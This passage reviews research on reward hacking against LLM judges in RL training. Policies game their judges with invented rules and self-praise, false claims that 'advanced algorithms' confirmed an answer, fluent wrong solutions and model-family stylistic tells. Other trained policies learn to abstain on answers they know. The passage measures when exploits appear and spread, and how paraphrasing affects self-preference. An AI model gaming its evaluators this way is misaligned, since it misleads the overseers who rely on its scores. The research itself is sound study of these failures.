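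In preliminary runs, Liu and colleagues had seen outputs written to obtain a high score, so they had already instructed the judges to check for them. They then rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this particular pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues used it to test two Llama policies on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. One was the policy already described, and the other was trained against an 8B judge that compared pairs of outputs. The figures below are win rates against the baseline, adjusted for style.

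| Model | Creative writing (%) | Hard prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama policy, 8B pairwise judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama policy, 4B scoring judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2 | 27.4 |

An 8-billion-parameter model that declines to write essays came third in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5. It did much worse on the hard prompts, which include software and mathematics questions, but still beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

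The policy trained against the pairwise judge came close to o3 on both sets. Without the style adjustment, it won 99.2% of comparisons on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts. Its outputs contained text that GPT-4.1 tended to mistake for further user requirements, which the policy's answer met and the baseline's did not. Training against a non-reasoning pairwise judge led to severe reward hacking of the ordinary kind, in which the gold scores fell, despite the judge's 90% static accuracy. Pairwise training took about six times as long, so Liu and colleagues ran it only with the Llama policy.

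The strategy appeared late in training. Gold scores rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then climbed much faster. A developer who stopped at step 500 would have seen modest, steady progress and little sign of the later jump. Other experiments on reward hacking ended before that point, including Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty runs and those in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, which lasted 300 steps with 256 outputs each. Not finding an exploit in such a short run is weak evidence that the judge has none.

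The policies that started from the two Qwen models did not reach the Llama policy's level, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difference in starting model. All the training judges were Qwen models, so sharing a developer with the judge gave these policies no visible advantage in finding the exploit. This comparison is weak evidence about model families in general, because the three starting models also differ in many other ways.

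Liu and colleagues report no human ratings, so nobody knows how much worse the trained policies' answers were overall than those of the original Llama model. This matters most for the pairwise policy, whose outputs did contain answers to the user. Arena-Hard also supports judges other than GPT-4.1. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) notes that GPT-4.1 is the default in the benchmark's code, while the documentation names Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official configuration. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are more stable, and they do not report whether Gemini also overrated the policies' outputs.

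### What agreement with a better judge leaves out

Distillation may explain why some exploits fooled the gold judge and others did not. A non-reasoning judge has weaknesses that the gold judge does not share, so outputs that exploit them score badly with the gold judge. A judge that has learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning probably makes many of the same mistakes, so a policy trained against it finds outputs that also fool the gold judge. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that gold scores rose only when the judge had access to the gold judge's reasoning.

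If the explanation is right, the rising gold scores partly measured how well the training judge had copied the gold judge's blind spots. The gold judge was a distillation source for the training judge, so the two were not independent. GPT-4.1 and the gold judge both come from OpenAI, so GPT-4.1's failure does not show that an unrelated model would have made the same mistake. Liu and colleagues suggest combining several judges or prompts, but they did not try this.

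The static test was very unlikely to catch this exploit. Invented rules followed by self-praise would have been extremely rare, if present at all, in its 738 examples, so a judge could give such outputs the top score every time without lowering its measured agreement.

Agreement can also miss more ordinary properties of a training signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tracks how often a judge gives every output in a GRPO group the same score, in which case the policy learns nothing from the scores, even if they are accurate.

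Other training runs had similar results. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), four large open-weight models performed alike as judges on a static benchmark, but the more capable ones kept more of their accuracy during training and allowed less reward hacking. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the paper's measure of exposure was a far better predictor of which flaws a policy would exploit than the judge's static accuracy was.

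Static scores are still useful. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which a static benchmark for mathematics tracked the results of best-of-N selection, a gentler form of optimisation. In Liu and colleagues' own results, more reasoning effort brought both higher agreement and better gold scores. A low static score is a good reason to reject a judge, but a high one does not establish that training against that judge will go well. A second judge can also give higher scores when there has been no real gain.

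### Training against a bias of known size

In Liu and colleagues' runs, the policies found flaws that nobody had planned, so it is hard to say how large each flaw was or when a policy began to use it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put the flaw in themselves. One judge scored each output against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge checked for a chosen feature, and the policy's reward was

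reward = rubric score + α × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if the output has the feature and 0 otherwise, and α was 0.5 in the main runs. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO. The first judge's score served as the measure of quality. As a check, two of the researchers graded outputs from 24 sampled training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

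The four features were particular words, a tone marked by blessing phrases, explicit self-praise and a fixed output format. Wang and colleagues tested each on two prompt sets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to earn the bonus while the rubric score stalled or fell.

They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which two measures were both high: the average gap between the full reward and the rubric score, and the share of top-scoring outputs that contained the feature. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, so they tried twelve combinations, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15% to 30%, and took the most common result as the onset. The range in the table runs from the earliest result to the latest.

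| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Format | None | – | – |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
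| VerInstruct | Tone | None | – | – |

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds that a good output (one with a rubric score above 0.5) has the feature, divided by the odds for the remaining outputs. A value below 1 means the feature is more common in the remaining outputs. Within each set of prompts, the policy exploited features with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training makes such features more common by rewarding the good outputs that contain them, and that the bonus then drives the increase. With three runs per set, the pattern is only suggestive, and it does not hold between sets. The VerInstruct word run has the highest ratio in the table but began hacking later than two of the HealthBench runs.

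Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the bonus in two settings, which bears more directly on debiasing:

| Setting | Onset, α = 1.0 | Onset, α = 0.5 | Onset, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, particular words | 70 | 91 | 133 |
| VerInstruct, format | 262 | 301 | 316 |

Reducing the bonus by 70%, to 0.3, delayed hacking in both settings but didn't prevent it. Once the format feature had reached 20% of high-scoring outputs, it took about 140 more steps to reach 30% with either bonus. GRPO's normalisation could explain this, because it can make a small bonus count for as much as a large one. But even 0.3 is almost a third of the rubric's full range, and a debiased judge's remaining bias could be far smaller.

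The hacked policies became worse at the task. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the policy trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, while a policy trained without any bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, the self-praise policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. These are single runs and the Arena-Hard gap is small, but a developer who relied on that benchmark would have preferred the worse policy here too.

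Dating the onset this way requires knowing the hidden bonus, which a developer would not know in practice. Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent that reads only the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores from a training run and compares early outputs with later ones. Its best version found all six cases, and its estimates of the onset were off by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time missed three of the six.

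None of the four features is self-preference. The self-praise bonus goes to any output that praises itself, whoever wrote it. The bonus for certain words is closer to self-preference. In one run, it rewarded words related to "empower". If those words were typical of the judge's own model family, they would be a sign that an output came from that family, and the run would show a policy learning to use that sign.

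A policy might find a model family's real tells more easily than the injected features. Wang and colleagues think that two of their runs did not lead to hacking because the policy seldom wrote the rewarded feature and so rarely received the bonus. A policy from the judge's own family would already write that family's tells fairly often. Their experiment could not have detected a judge's preference for its own family's text, because both judges and the policy were Qwen models. If the first judge had this preference, it was already part of the score Wang and colleagues used to measure quality.

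## Which exploitable signal a policy finds first, and what carries over to new prompts

In the runs by Wang and colleagues, every planted feature earned the same bonus, but the policy exploited some of them hundreds of steps sooner than others. A debiased judge may still have several small biases, so a developer would want to know which one a policy will find first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tests a predictor that combines a property of the judge with a property of the policy.

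### Exposure

The predictor applies to judges that accept or reject an answer. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Exposure is the number of accepted examples to expect in each training step:

exposure = N × p × FPR

Here N is the number of outputs per step, p (the propensity) is the share of the starting policy's outputs that contain the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern.

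One of the paper's starting policies sometimes skipped the mathematics and wrote that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. Less often, it wrote that the answer was correct and could be proven. The judge was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, and each step had 256 outputs.

| Pattern | Share of outputs | Outputs per step | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 5.5 | 61% | 3.3 |
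| Claim of proof | 0.59% | 1.5 | 90% | 1.4 |

In training, the policy exploited the claim of authority first, starting at step 60, which was within the range of steps 44 to 153 predicted before training. The claim of proof would look like the more serious flaw in a test of the judge alone, but the policy produced it so rarely that it would earn fewer rewards.

### The seeding experiment

The researchers trained the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on math problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. The study covered 14 patterns that such judges sometimes accept, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and text made to look like a system message. The researchers measured each pattern's false-positive rate by submitting it as the answer to 471 problems.

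They then set the propensities themselves. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these percentages rotated across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared at every level. They used seven judges and 36 main runs of 300 steps each, including three controls with no seeded patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrong but accepted outputs of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations.

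In all 12 runs where the policy exploited at least one pattern, it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs and the highest propensity in only two. The policy also exploited patterns with higher exposure sooner, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps this took. It did not exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs.

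The false-positive rate is still informative by itself. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern outranked an unexploited one 97.4% of the time when ranked by exposure and 93.7% when ranked by false-positive rate. The advantage of exposure comes from flaws that the judge readily accepts but the policy rarely produces.

Seeded patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would normally include by accident. The researchers therefore ran six more tests with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which either the false-positive rate or the propensity gave a different prediction from exposure. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six tests, including the run in the table above.

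All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the original policy solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. GRPO's group-normalised advantage may explain this, because an accepted trick gets a larger advantage when the judge rejects most of the other outputs in its group. If the judge accepts two outputs out of eight, each gets an advantage of 1.7, compared with 0.8 if it accepts five. The hard and easy problems also came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. Chen and colleagues found that a strong judge's harmful self-preference occurs on problems it cannot solve. If those problems are also hard for the policy, the judge would make its mistakes where training amplifies them most.

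Exposure predicts which pattern a policy exploits first, but not necessarily which one it exploits in the end. In four of the two-pattern runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the lower false-positive rate. In three of these, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300. Once a pattern fills most of a group, it earns only an average score, so another pattern that the judge accepts more often can overtake it, provided the policy still occasionally writes that other pattern. A developer who stops a run early may therefore see a different exploit from the one that would eventually dominate.

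### Blocking one pattern

Four further runs come closest to a test of debiasing. The researchers repeated earlier runs with a rule that always rejected one pattern, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none.

In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. This did not change which pattern the policy found first, because the policy had exploited a different one before the rule was added and exploited the same one again afterward.

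In the other two runs, the rule blocked the pattern the policy originally exploited. One policy moved to the pattern with the next-highest exposure, as predicted, and the other moved to the pattern that ranked third. In that run, the predicted pattern didn't spread because the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for all of the starting policy's outputs. Blocking the original exploit delayed the next one by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

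There were few runs, and only two required a prediction about what would replace an exploit. Still, they show a simpler route to a new exploit than the bias substitution Lamparth and colleagues describe. The policy already wrote several patterns that the judge would accept, so the patterns did not have to be correlated.

### Patterns a policy already writes

The researchers had to seed the patterns because the original policy almost never wrote them. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled outputs contained any of the 14. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the patterns' combined exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than the exposure of any pattern the policies exploited first. The three control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiments therefore show which available pattern a policy will exploit, but they don't show that a policy will discover a pattern it almost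 never produces.

Fine-tuning data can supply such patterns unintentionally. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned models on about 15,600 examples written by another model. Only 1.2% of the examples contained reward hacking, but they had a large effect on later reinforcement learning. A policy fine-tuned on text from the judge's model family would presumably pick up that family's recognizable traits in the same way, since they would appear in far more than 1.2% of the examples.

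Policies can find some exploits without seeding. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, small Qwen2.5 policies learned to write fluent wrong solutions when trained on school mathematics against judges that saw no reference answer. In one solution that a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

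In nine of the twelve pairings of policy and judge, the judge's false-positive rate rose 30% of the way from its starting level to 100% in fewer than 25 steps on average. With a 3B Qwen judge and the smaller policy, the judge accepted 57% of answers to held-out questions at the start and 91% after 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

Frequent exposure helps explain the speed. Early in training, about 76% of this policy's sampled answers were wrong, and the judge initially accepted about 27% of wrong answers. With 64 outputs per step, that is about 13 accepted wrong answers each step. This calculation is rough because the judge returned a graded score rather than a simple verdict, but the policy encountered accepted wrong answers hundreds of times as often as the unseeded tricks.

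A model family's style probably resembles the fluent wrong answers more than the lone "{", because a policy from the judge's family already writes in that style. This is an inference, since neither study measured self-preference. Such a policy would also avoid the difficulty that Wang and colleagues' policy had in producing one of the planted features. When directly asked for each feature, their policy succeeded at least 95% of the time for the words, tone and self-praise, but only 66% for the format. The format was also the slowest to spread once the policy had found it.

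How much would a common tell matter if debiasing had left only a small preference for it? *Which Loopholes Get Found?* provides a second score that helps with this, based on a pattern's expected advantage:

p × (a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Here a is the judge's acceptance rate for outputs with the pattern, and q is its acceptance rate for all outputs. In one of the seeded runs, the policy wrote "{" in 2.5% of its outputs, the judge accepted 69% of those outputs, and q was about 21.5%, which gives a score of 0.028.

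Now suppose a tell appears in 30% of outputs. Outputs with and without it are equally good, but the judge accepts 25% of those with the tell and 20% of the rest. Then q is again 21.5%, and the score is 0.026. A preference of five percentage points for a common tell therefore produces almost as much total reinforcement as a glaring flaw that the policy rarely triggers.

The tell would spread more slowly than "{", because its reinforcement is divided among twelve times as many outputs, and each one receives about a fourteenth of the advantage that "{" does. However, the tell would not have to compete with real improvement, since a policy can add a favourite phrase to a good answer, whereas writing "{" means giving up on the problem.

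Evidence is mixed on whether a policy can more easily fool a judge from its own model family. Among the judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the Qwen judge was the hardest for a Qwen policy to fool. Late in training, its false-positive rate had risen 37% of the way to 100%, compared with 67% for a Llama judge and 85% for an OLMo judge. But the Qwen judge was also the best at telling right answers from wrong ones, and school mathematics leaves little room for stylistic preference.

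*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) gives some evidence to the contrary. Judges instructed or fine-tuned to prefer a particular animal scored lists of invented syllables or numbers. Training on these scores slightly shifted the preferences of a policy built on the same model as the judge in 17 of 46 valid settings. Kim and Choi detected no such transfer from judges of the other model family they tested.

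### What carries over to new prompts

An exploit does more harm if the policy also uses it on prompts it never saw in training. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs with two policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policies answered short factual questions from memory or replied "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one earned 0 and an abstention earned 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the grader had a more than 50% chance of accepting the answer. Each run trained the policy on 750 questions for 120 steps of GRPO, then tested it on roughly 750 new ones.

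What a policy learns from a grader's mistakes about individual answers hardly carries over to new questions. In one experiment, the grader rewarded an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong question-and-answer pairs. After training, the grader rewarded 83% to 85% of the policies' remaining wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of their wrong answers to new questions, which is what chance would give. The policies had memorised which wrong answers the grader rewarded.

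Real judges produced a similar result. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was three points.

A grader's mistakes about the form of an answer carry over to new questions much more. Yue and Vance built a grader that rewarded all correct answers and also 80% of wrong answers that were at least five words long. In all eight runs, the policies gave longer answers to new questions too. To compare mistakes, they divided each one's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions, so 0 means nothing carried over and 1 means everything did.

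| What the grader got wrong | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Rewarded an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Rewarded wrong answers that other judges rejected | 0.09 |
| Rewarded wrong answers, including those that judges accept in common | 0.26 |
| Rewarded long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejected right answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

A policy can give a long answer to any question, but a particular wrong answer fits only one. The same distinction may explain the bottom row, because a policy can recognise a kind of question even when the question is new.

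### Twelve verdicts that removed a category

Yue and Vance found the most striking case of spread in questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. The training set contained twelve such questions that Llama answered correctly. A Qwen judge, set to accept answers only with very high confidence, rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 other former-state capital questions it had answered correctly before training, but it still named the capitals of present-day countries.

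To test whether these few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the live judge with a fixed copy of its verdicts at a more lenient setting, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They changed only the verdicts on the twelve questions. When the grader accepted all twelve, Llama refused an average of 5% of the unseen former-state capitals over three runs (range 0% to 13%). When it rejected all twelve, Llama refused an average of 90% (range 79% to 100%).

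The Llama policies trained against the strict judge could still name most of the capitals they had declined to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the policies answered 94% of those questions correctly. The problem was also hard to see in overall figures. In the twelve-verdict experiment, the policies abstained on 8% of ordinary test questions when the grader accepted the twelve answers and on 6% when it rejected them. They scored 74.1 and 71.4 out of 100, respectively, against the answer key.

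The twelve questions make up 1.6% of the 750 in the training set. On a static test of average accuracy over those 750 questions, a judge that preserves the category and one that removes it could therefore differ by at most 1.6 points. Tests of self-preference that average over tasks have the same weakness, and a policy may learn to recognise the questions on which the judge is biased.

Combining judges did not solve this problem. Yue and Vance trained policies against the majority verdict of five judges, set to accept 35% of the untrained policies' answers. The Qwen policy then refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it could name before training, and the Llama policy refused 95%. The jury distinguished right from wrong answers better than its members did, but the members tended to reject the same answers, so the jury still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. A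 more lenient jury would have rejected only two to four, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy against one.

When a judge's bias was weaker, its effect on the policy was harder to predict. At the setting that matched the answer key's leniency, an OLMo judge rejected 44% of Llama's correct answers about former states, but the policies it trained refused only 7% of those questions. The Qwen judge rejected 30% at its equivalent setting, and its policies refused 42%. Reducing a judge's bias may protect the policy, but these results don't show how much reduction is enough.

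### Why a reward for style should spread

A tell is usually a feature of form, so it can appear in answers to many different questions. If a debiased judge still rewards one, the long-answer result suggests that the policy will also use it on new prompts. Favouritism towards one wrong answer would probably affect fewer prompts. This inference extends results on factual questions to the style of a model family, and Yue and Vance did not test open-ended writing.

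OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit in a commercial system that spread beyond the prompts on which it was rewarded. It traces the system's frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward for that personality favoured outputs with these words over other outputs for the same task. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but as the words became more common with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

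The spread was proportional, so the habit stayed concentrated where the reward had applied. Nerdy conversations made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI also found many of these words in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, and describes how a model's own outputs can return to it as training examples. This reuse would make a tell more likely before the next round of reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI investigated its own products rather than running a controlled experiment, and it does not say whether an LLM judge supplied the reward.

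The type of prompt can limit how far an exploit spreads. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), policies trained with a reward model on open-ended chat prompts wrote an average of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval, compared with 668 for the original model. On the mathematics problems in MATH500, every trained policy stayed close to the original length. A signal that suits conversation might likewise be absent from mathematical solutions, so a developer who checks only those solutions could miss it.

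The training recipe also affects how much a policy's answers change. Yue and Vance used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2, much heavier than the one Lamparth and colleagues used in their length experiment. On new questions, 8% to 17% of the policies' answers differed from those of the untrained models with the penalty, compared with 22% to 94% without it. In one run without the penalty, a smaller policy from IBM's Granite family answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

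## Training through a paraphraser: which tells survive rewriting

Rewording every output before the judge reads it should weaken any preference that depends on a model family's phrasing. But a paraphraser has to keep an answer's meaning and usually keeps its layout, so a judge can still reward tells in either.

### What the policy learns from a rewritten output

For each prompt x, the policy writes an output y, the paraphraser turns it into P(y), and the judge scores P(y). The training algorithm credits the score to y, because y is the text whose probability it can change. A paraphraser may reword the same output differently each time, so over many steps the policy learns from an average:

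r̃(x, y) = average of r(x, P(y)) over the possible rewrites

This average replaces r in the formula for the optimal policy. If the paraphraser always replaces a phrase with the same neutral wording, the phrase doesn't affect the reward, however strongly the judge favours it. Anything in y that changes the score after rewriting still affects the reward.

The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, limits what a judge can learn about the author from the rewritten text:

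I(M; P(Y)) ≤ I(M; Y)

M is the model that wrote the text, Y is the text, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds because anyone with the original text could run the paraphraser on it, so the rewrite can't make M easier to guess. This assumes that the paraphraser sees only the text and treats every author's text alike. The inequality doesn't guarantee that the rewrite removes any information about M.

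Suppose two models write equal numbers of texts, and a phrase appears in 30% of the first model's texts and 2% of the second's. A judge that uses only this phrase can identify which model wrote a text 64% of the time. If the paraphraser removes the phrase nine times out of ten and never adds it, the shares fall to 3% and 0.2%, and the judge's accuracy falls to 51.4%. But where the phrase survives, the odds are still 15 to 1 that the first model wrote the text.

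### Small changes that reduced self-preference

Mahbub and Feng tested how rewriting existing answers affects self-preference, without training a policy. Their five judges ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V3. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading-comprehension dataset with known answers and passages of about 4,200 words. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason, then judged pairs of answers.

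Mahbub and Feng dropped verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, and pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. They then focused on the harmful cases, in which only the rival was right. In these cases, the correlation between self-recognition and self-preference was 0.63.

To make the judge's answer harder to recognise, they had Llama-3.3-70B, which was not one of the judges, replace two words in its reason with synonyms. Self-recognition fell, and the judges chose the rival's correct answer more often. Mahbub and Feng repeated the test with four more judges:

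| Judge | Correct in harmful cases, original (%) | With synonyms (%) | Self-recognition, original (%) | With synonyms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

Accuracy rose by three to seven points, but three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

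To check whether the synonyms worked simply by making the answers worse, Mahbub and Feng also had judges compare original and altered answers written by other models. The changes affected these verdicts much less than they affected judges' verdicts on their own answers. Thirty hired annotators made a total of 2,500 judgments comparing 500 answers before and after the change, and found no difference in quality.

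Synonym replacement can also weaken a judge's justified preference for its own correct answers. When Mahbub and Feng included cases where the judge's own answer was correct, overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the original five.

Mahbub and Feng then tried a similar change on code. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B judged their own solutions to programming problems against those of six other models. A separate model restyled the code without changing its comments, and Mahbub and Feng discarded any version whose output differed from the original's. In the harmful cases, accuracy rose in eight of the twelve pairings of judge and rival and stayed the same in the other four.

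The code results don't fit well with self-recognition as the cause. The largest gain came when Llama-3.3-70B judged its own code against GPT-3.5's. Its accuracy rose from 22.7% to 54.5%, but its self-recognition barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%. Some samples also look very small. One reported rise, from 66.67% to 83.33%, is what one more correct verdict out of six would produce.

### Why self-preference came back

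Mahbub and Feng next had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. Both self-recognition and harmful self-preference increased, though the bias should have almost disappeared if style were its only cause.

Their explanation is that shared belief replaced style as the source of the judge's preference. In every harmful case, the two answers choose different options, and a faithful paraphrase has to keep each choice. Once the styles matched, the main remaining difference was that only one answer agreed with the judge's own choice.

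To compare the two influences, they swapped the reasons, pairing the judge's option with the rival's reason and the rival's option with the judge's. The three larger judges became more likely to pick the rival's correct option when it came with their own reasoning. For these judges, a familiar explanation could matter more than disagreement about the answer. The weaker judges became less accurate because the rival's reasoning reinforced their original wrong choice.

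The paraphrasing result has another possible explanation. Mahbub and Feng paraphrased only the rival's answer, so any trace of rewriting was a clue to authorship. The data-processing inequality does not rule out a rise in self-recognition here, because whether an answer was paraphrased depended on who wrote it. Paraphrasing may also have made the rival's answers worse, since the quality checks they describe cover synonym replacement, not paraphrasing. They did not test rewriting both answers, which would be closer to a training pipeline where every output in a GRPO group passes through the same paraphraser.

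If shared belief survives rewriting, a judge will reward a policy for repeating the judge's mistakes. Yue and Vance's results suggest that errors about individual facts would have little effect on answers to new questions. A broader opinion, such as how much risk a user should take, could affect many more answers. Shared belief would matter less on prompts like the showerhead question, where both answers recommend the same remedy.

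### How much evidence of authorship remains

Researchers can measure what survives rewriting by training classifiers to identify which model wrote a text. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this for five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) compared one model from each of eight families. Both used GPT-4o mini as the paraphraser. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) studied seven models' summaries of financial risks.

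| Study | Chance (%) | Original (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Translation (%) | Most damaging change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 20 | 97.1 | 91.4 | 91.8, into Chinese | 58.1, one-paragraph summary |
| Modarres and colleagues | 12.5 | 81.4 | 71.9 | – | 55.9, paraphrase with formatting, punctuation and opening and closing words removed |
| Armstrong | 14.3 | 98.7 | 53.1 | 96.7, to another language and back | 29.0, rewritten in the style of company filings |

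Paraphrasing reduced accuracy by six to ten points in the first two studies and by 46 points in Armstrong's, probably mainly because the training data differed. Sun and colleagues trained their classifiers on rewritten texts, while Armstrong's figures come from a classifier trained only on originals. When Armstrong added rewritten texts to the training data, a similar classifier identified the author of 99.3% to 99.8% of rewritten texts. The paraphraser had disguised the tells but left enough information for a classifier to learn the new patterns.

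A judge that has never seen paraphrases of its own family's text may be more like the classifier trained only on originals. It could show little self-recognition on rewritten text that still contains plenty of evidence about its author. Later fine-tuning on paraphrased outputs could teach the judge to use that evidence.

How much evidence of authorship a text contains also depends on the task. Modarres and colleagues identified the author of 95.3% of unmodified responses that gave arguments or advice, but only 35.9% of those that rewrote a passage from the prompt. A paraphraser has more tells to remove when the prompt lets the model choose what to include. Longer responses also contain more evidence. After paraphrasing and stripping, accuracy was 27% with 50 words from the end of a response and rose steadily with more text.

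Model families are easier to tell apart than models within the same family. After full paraphrasing, Modarres and colleagues could distinguish Llama models from one another only 56% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the policy and judge come from the same family, a judge that can't tell its own text from the policy's may favour both.

### Tells in word choice, structure and content

Modarres and colleagues also trained separate classifiers on different kinds of evidence.

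| Evidence available to the classifier | Original (%) | Paraphrased (%) | Paraphrased and stripped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, layout, punctuation and repetition | 52.4 | 48.1 | 23.1 |
| Grammar and vocabulary statistics | 60.7 | 53.3 | 41.8 |
| Words and character sequences | 80.1 | 68.2 | 53.9 |
| Text embedding, which mainly represents meaning | 66.0 | 57.8 | 41.9 |

Word choice was the best single source of evidence about which model wrote a response, both before and after paraphrasing. When Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and shuffled the words in each response, their classifier still identified the chat model 88.9% of the time. Words may remain informative after rewriting because a paraphraser can replace a habitual opening such as "certainly" but has less freedom to change names, technical terms and examples.

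Structure mostly survived paraphrasing, partly because Modarres and colleagues told the paraphraser to keep the paragraphs, lists and approximate length. Their classifier's accuracy on structural evidence fell by only four points with paraphrasing, but by another 25 when they also stripped the text. Formatting alone can be a strong tell. When Sun and colleagues replaced all the words with placeholders and kept only markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, their classifier still identified the model 73.1% of the time. A developer can easily strip formatting before passing an output to the judge, but the judge then can't reward a list that helps the reader.

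Tells in content are harder to remove without changing the answer. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) collected 61,608 stories averaging almost 5,000 words, written by human authors and five language models. They used language models to record features of each story's plot, characters and handling of time. With stylistic features excluded, a classifier identified the source with a macro-F1 score of 68.4, a measure of accuracy that gives each source equal weight. Random guessing among the six sources would score about 17. Adding stylistic features raised the score to 77.3.

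GPT's stories often used gossip to move the plot along, for example, while Claude's had unusually little escalation. A paraphraser that preserves the plot will preserve these habits. The score may overstate how well content separates the models, because one of the six sources is human writing, which Russell and colleagues found easy to distinguish from the rest.

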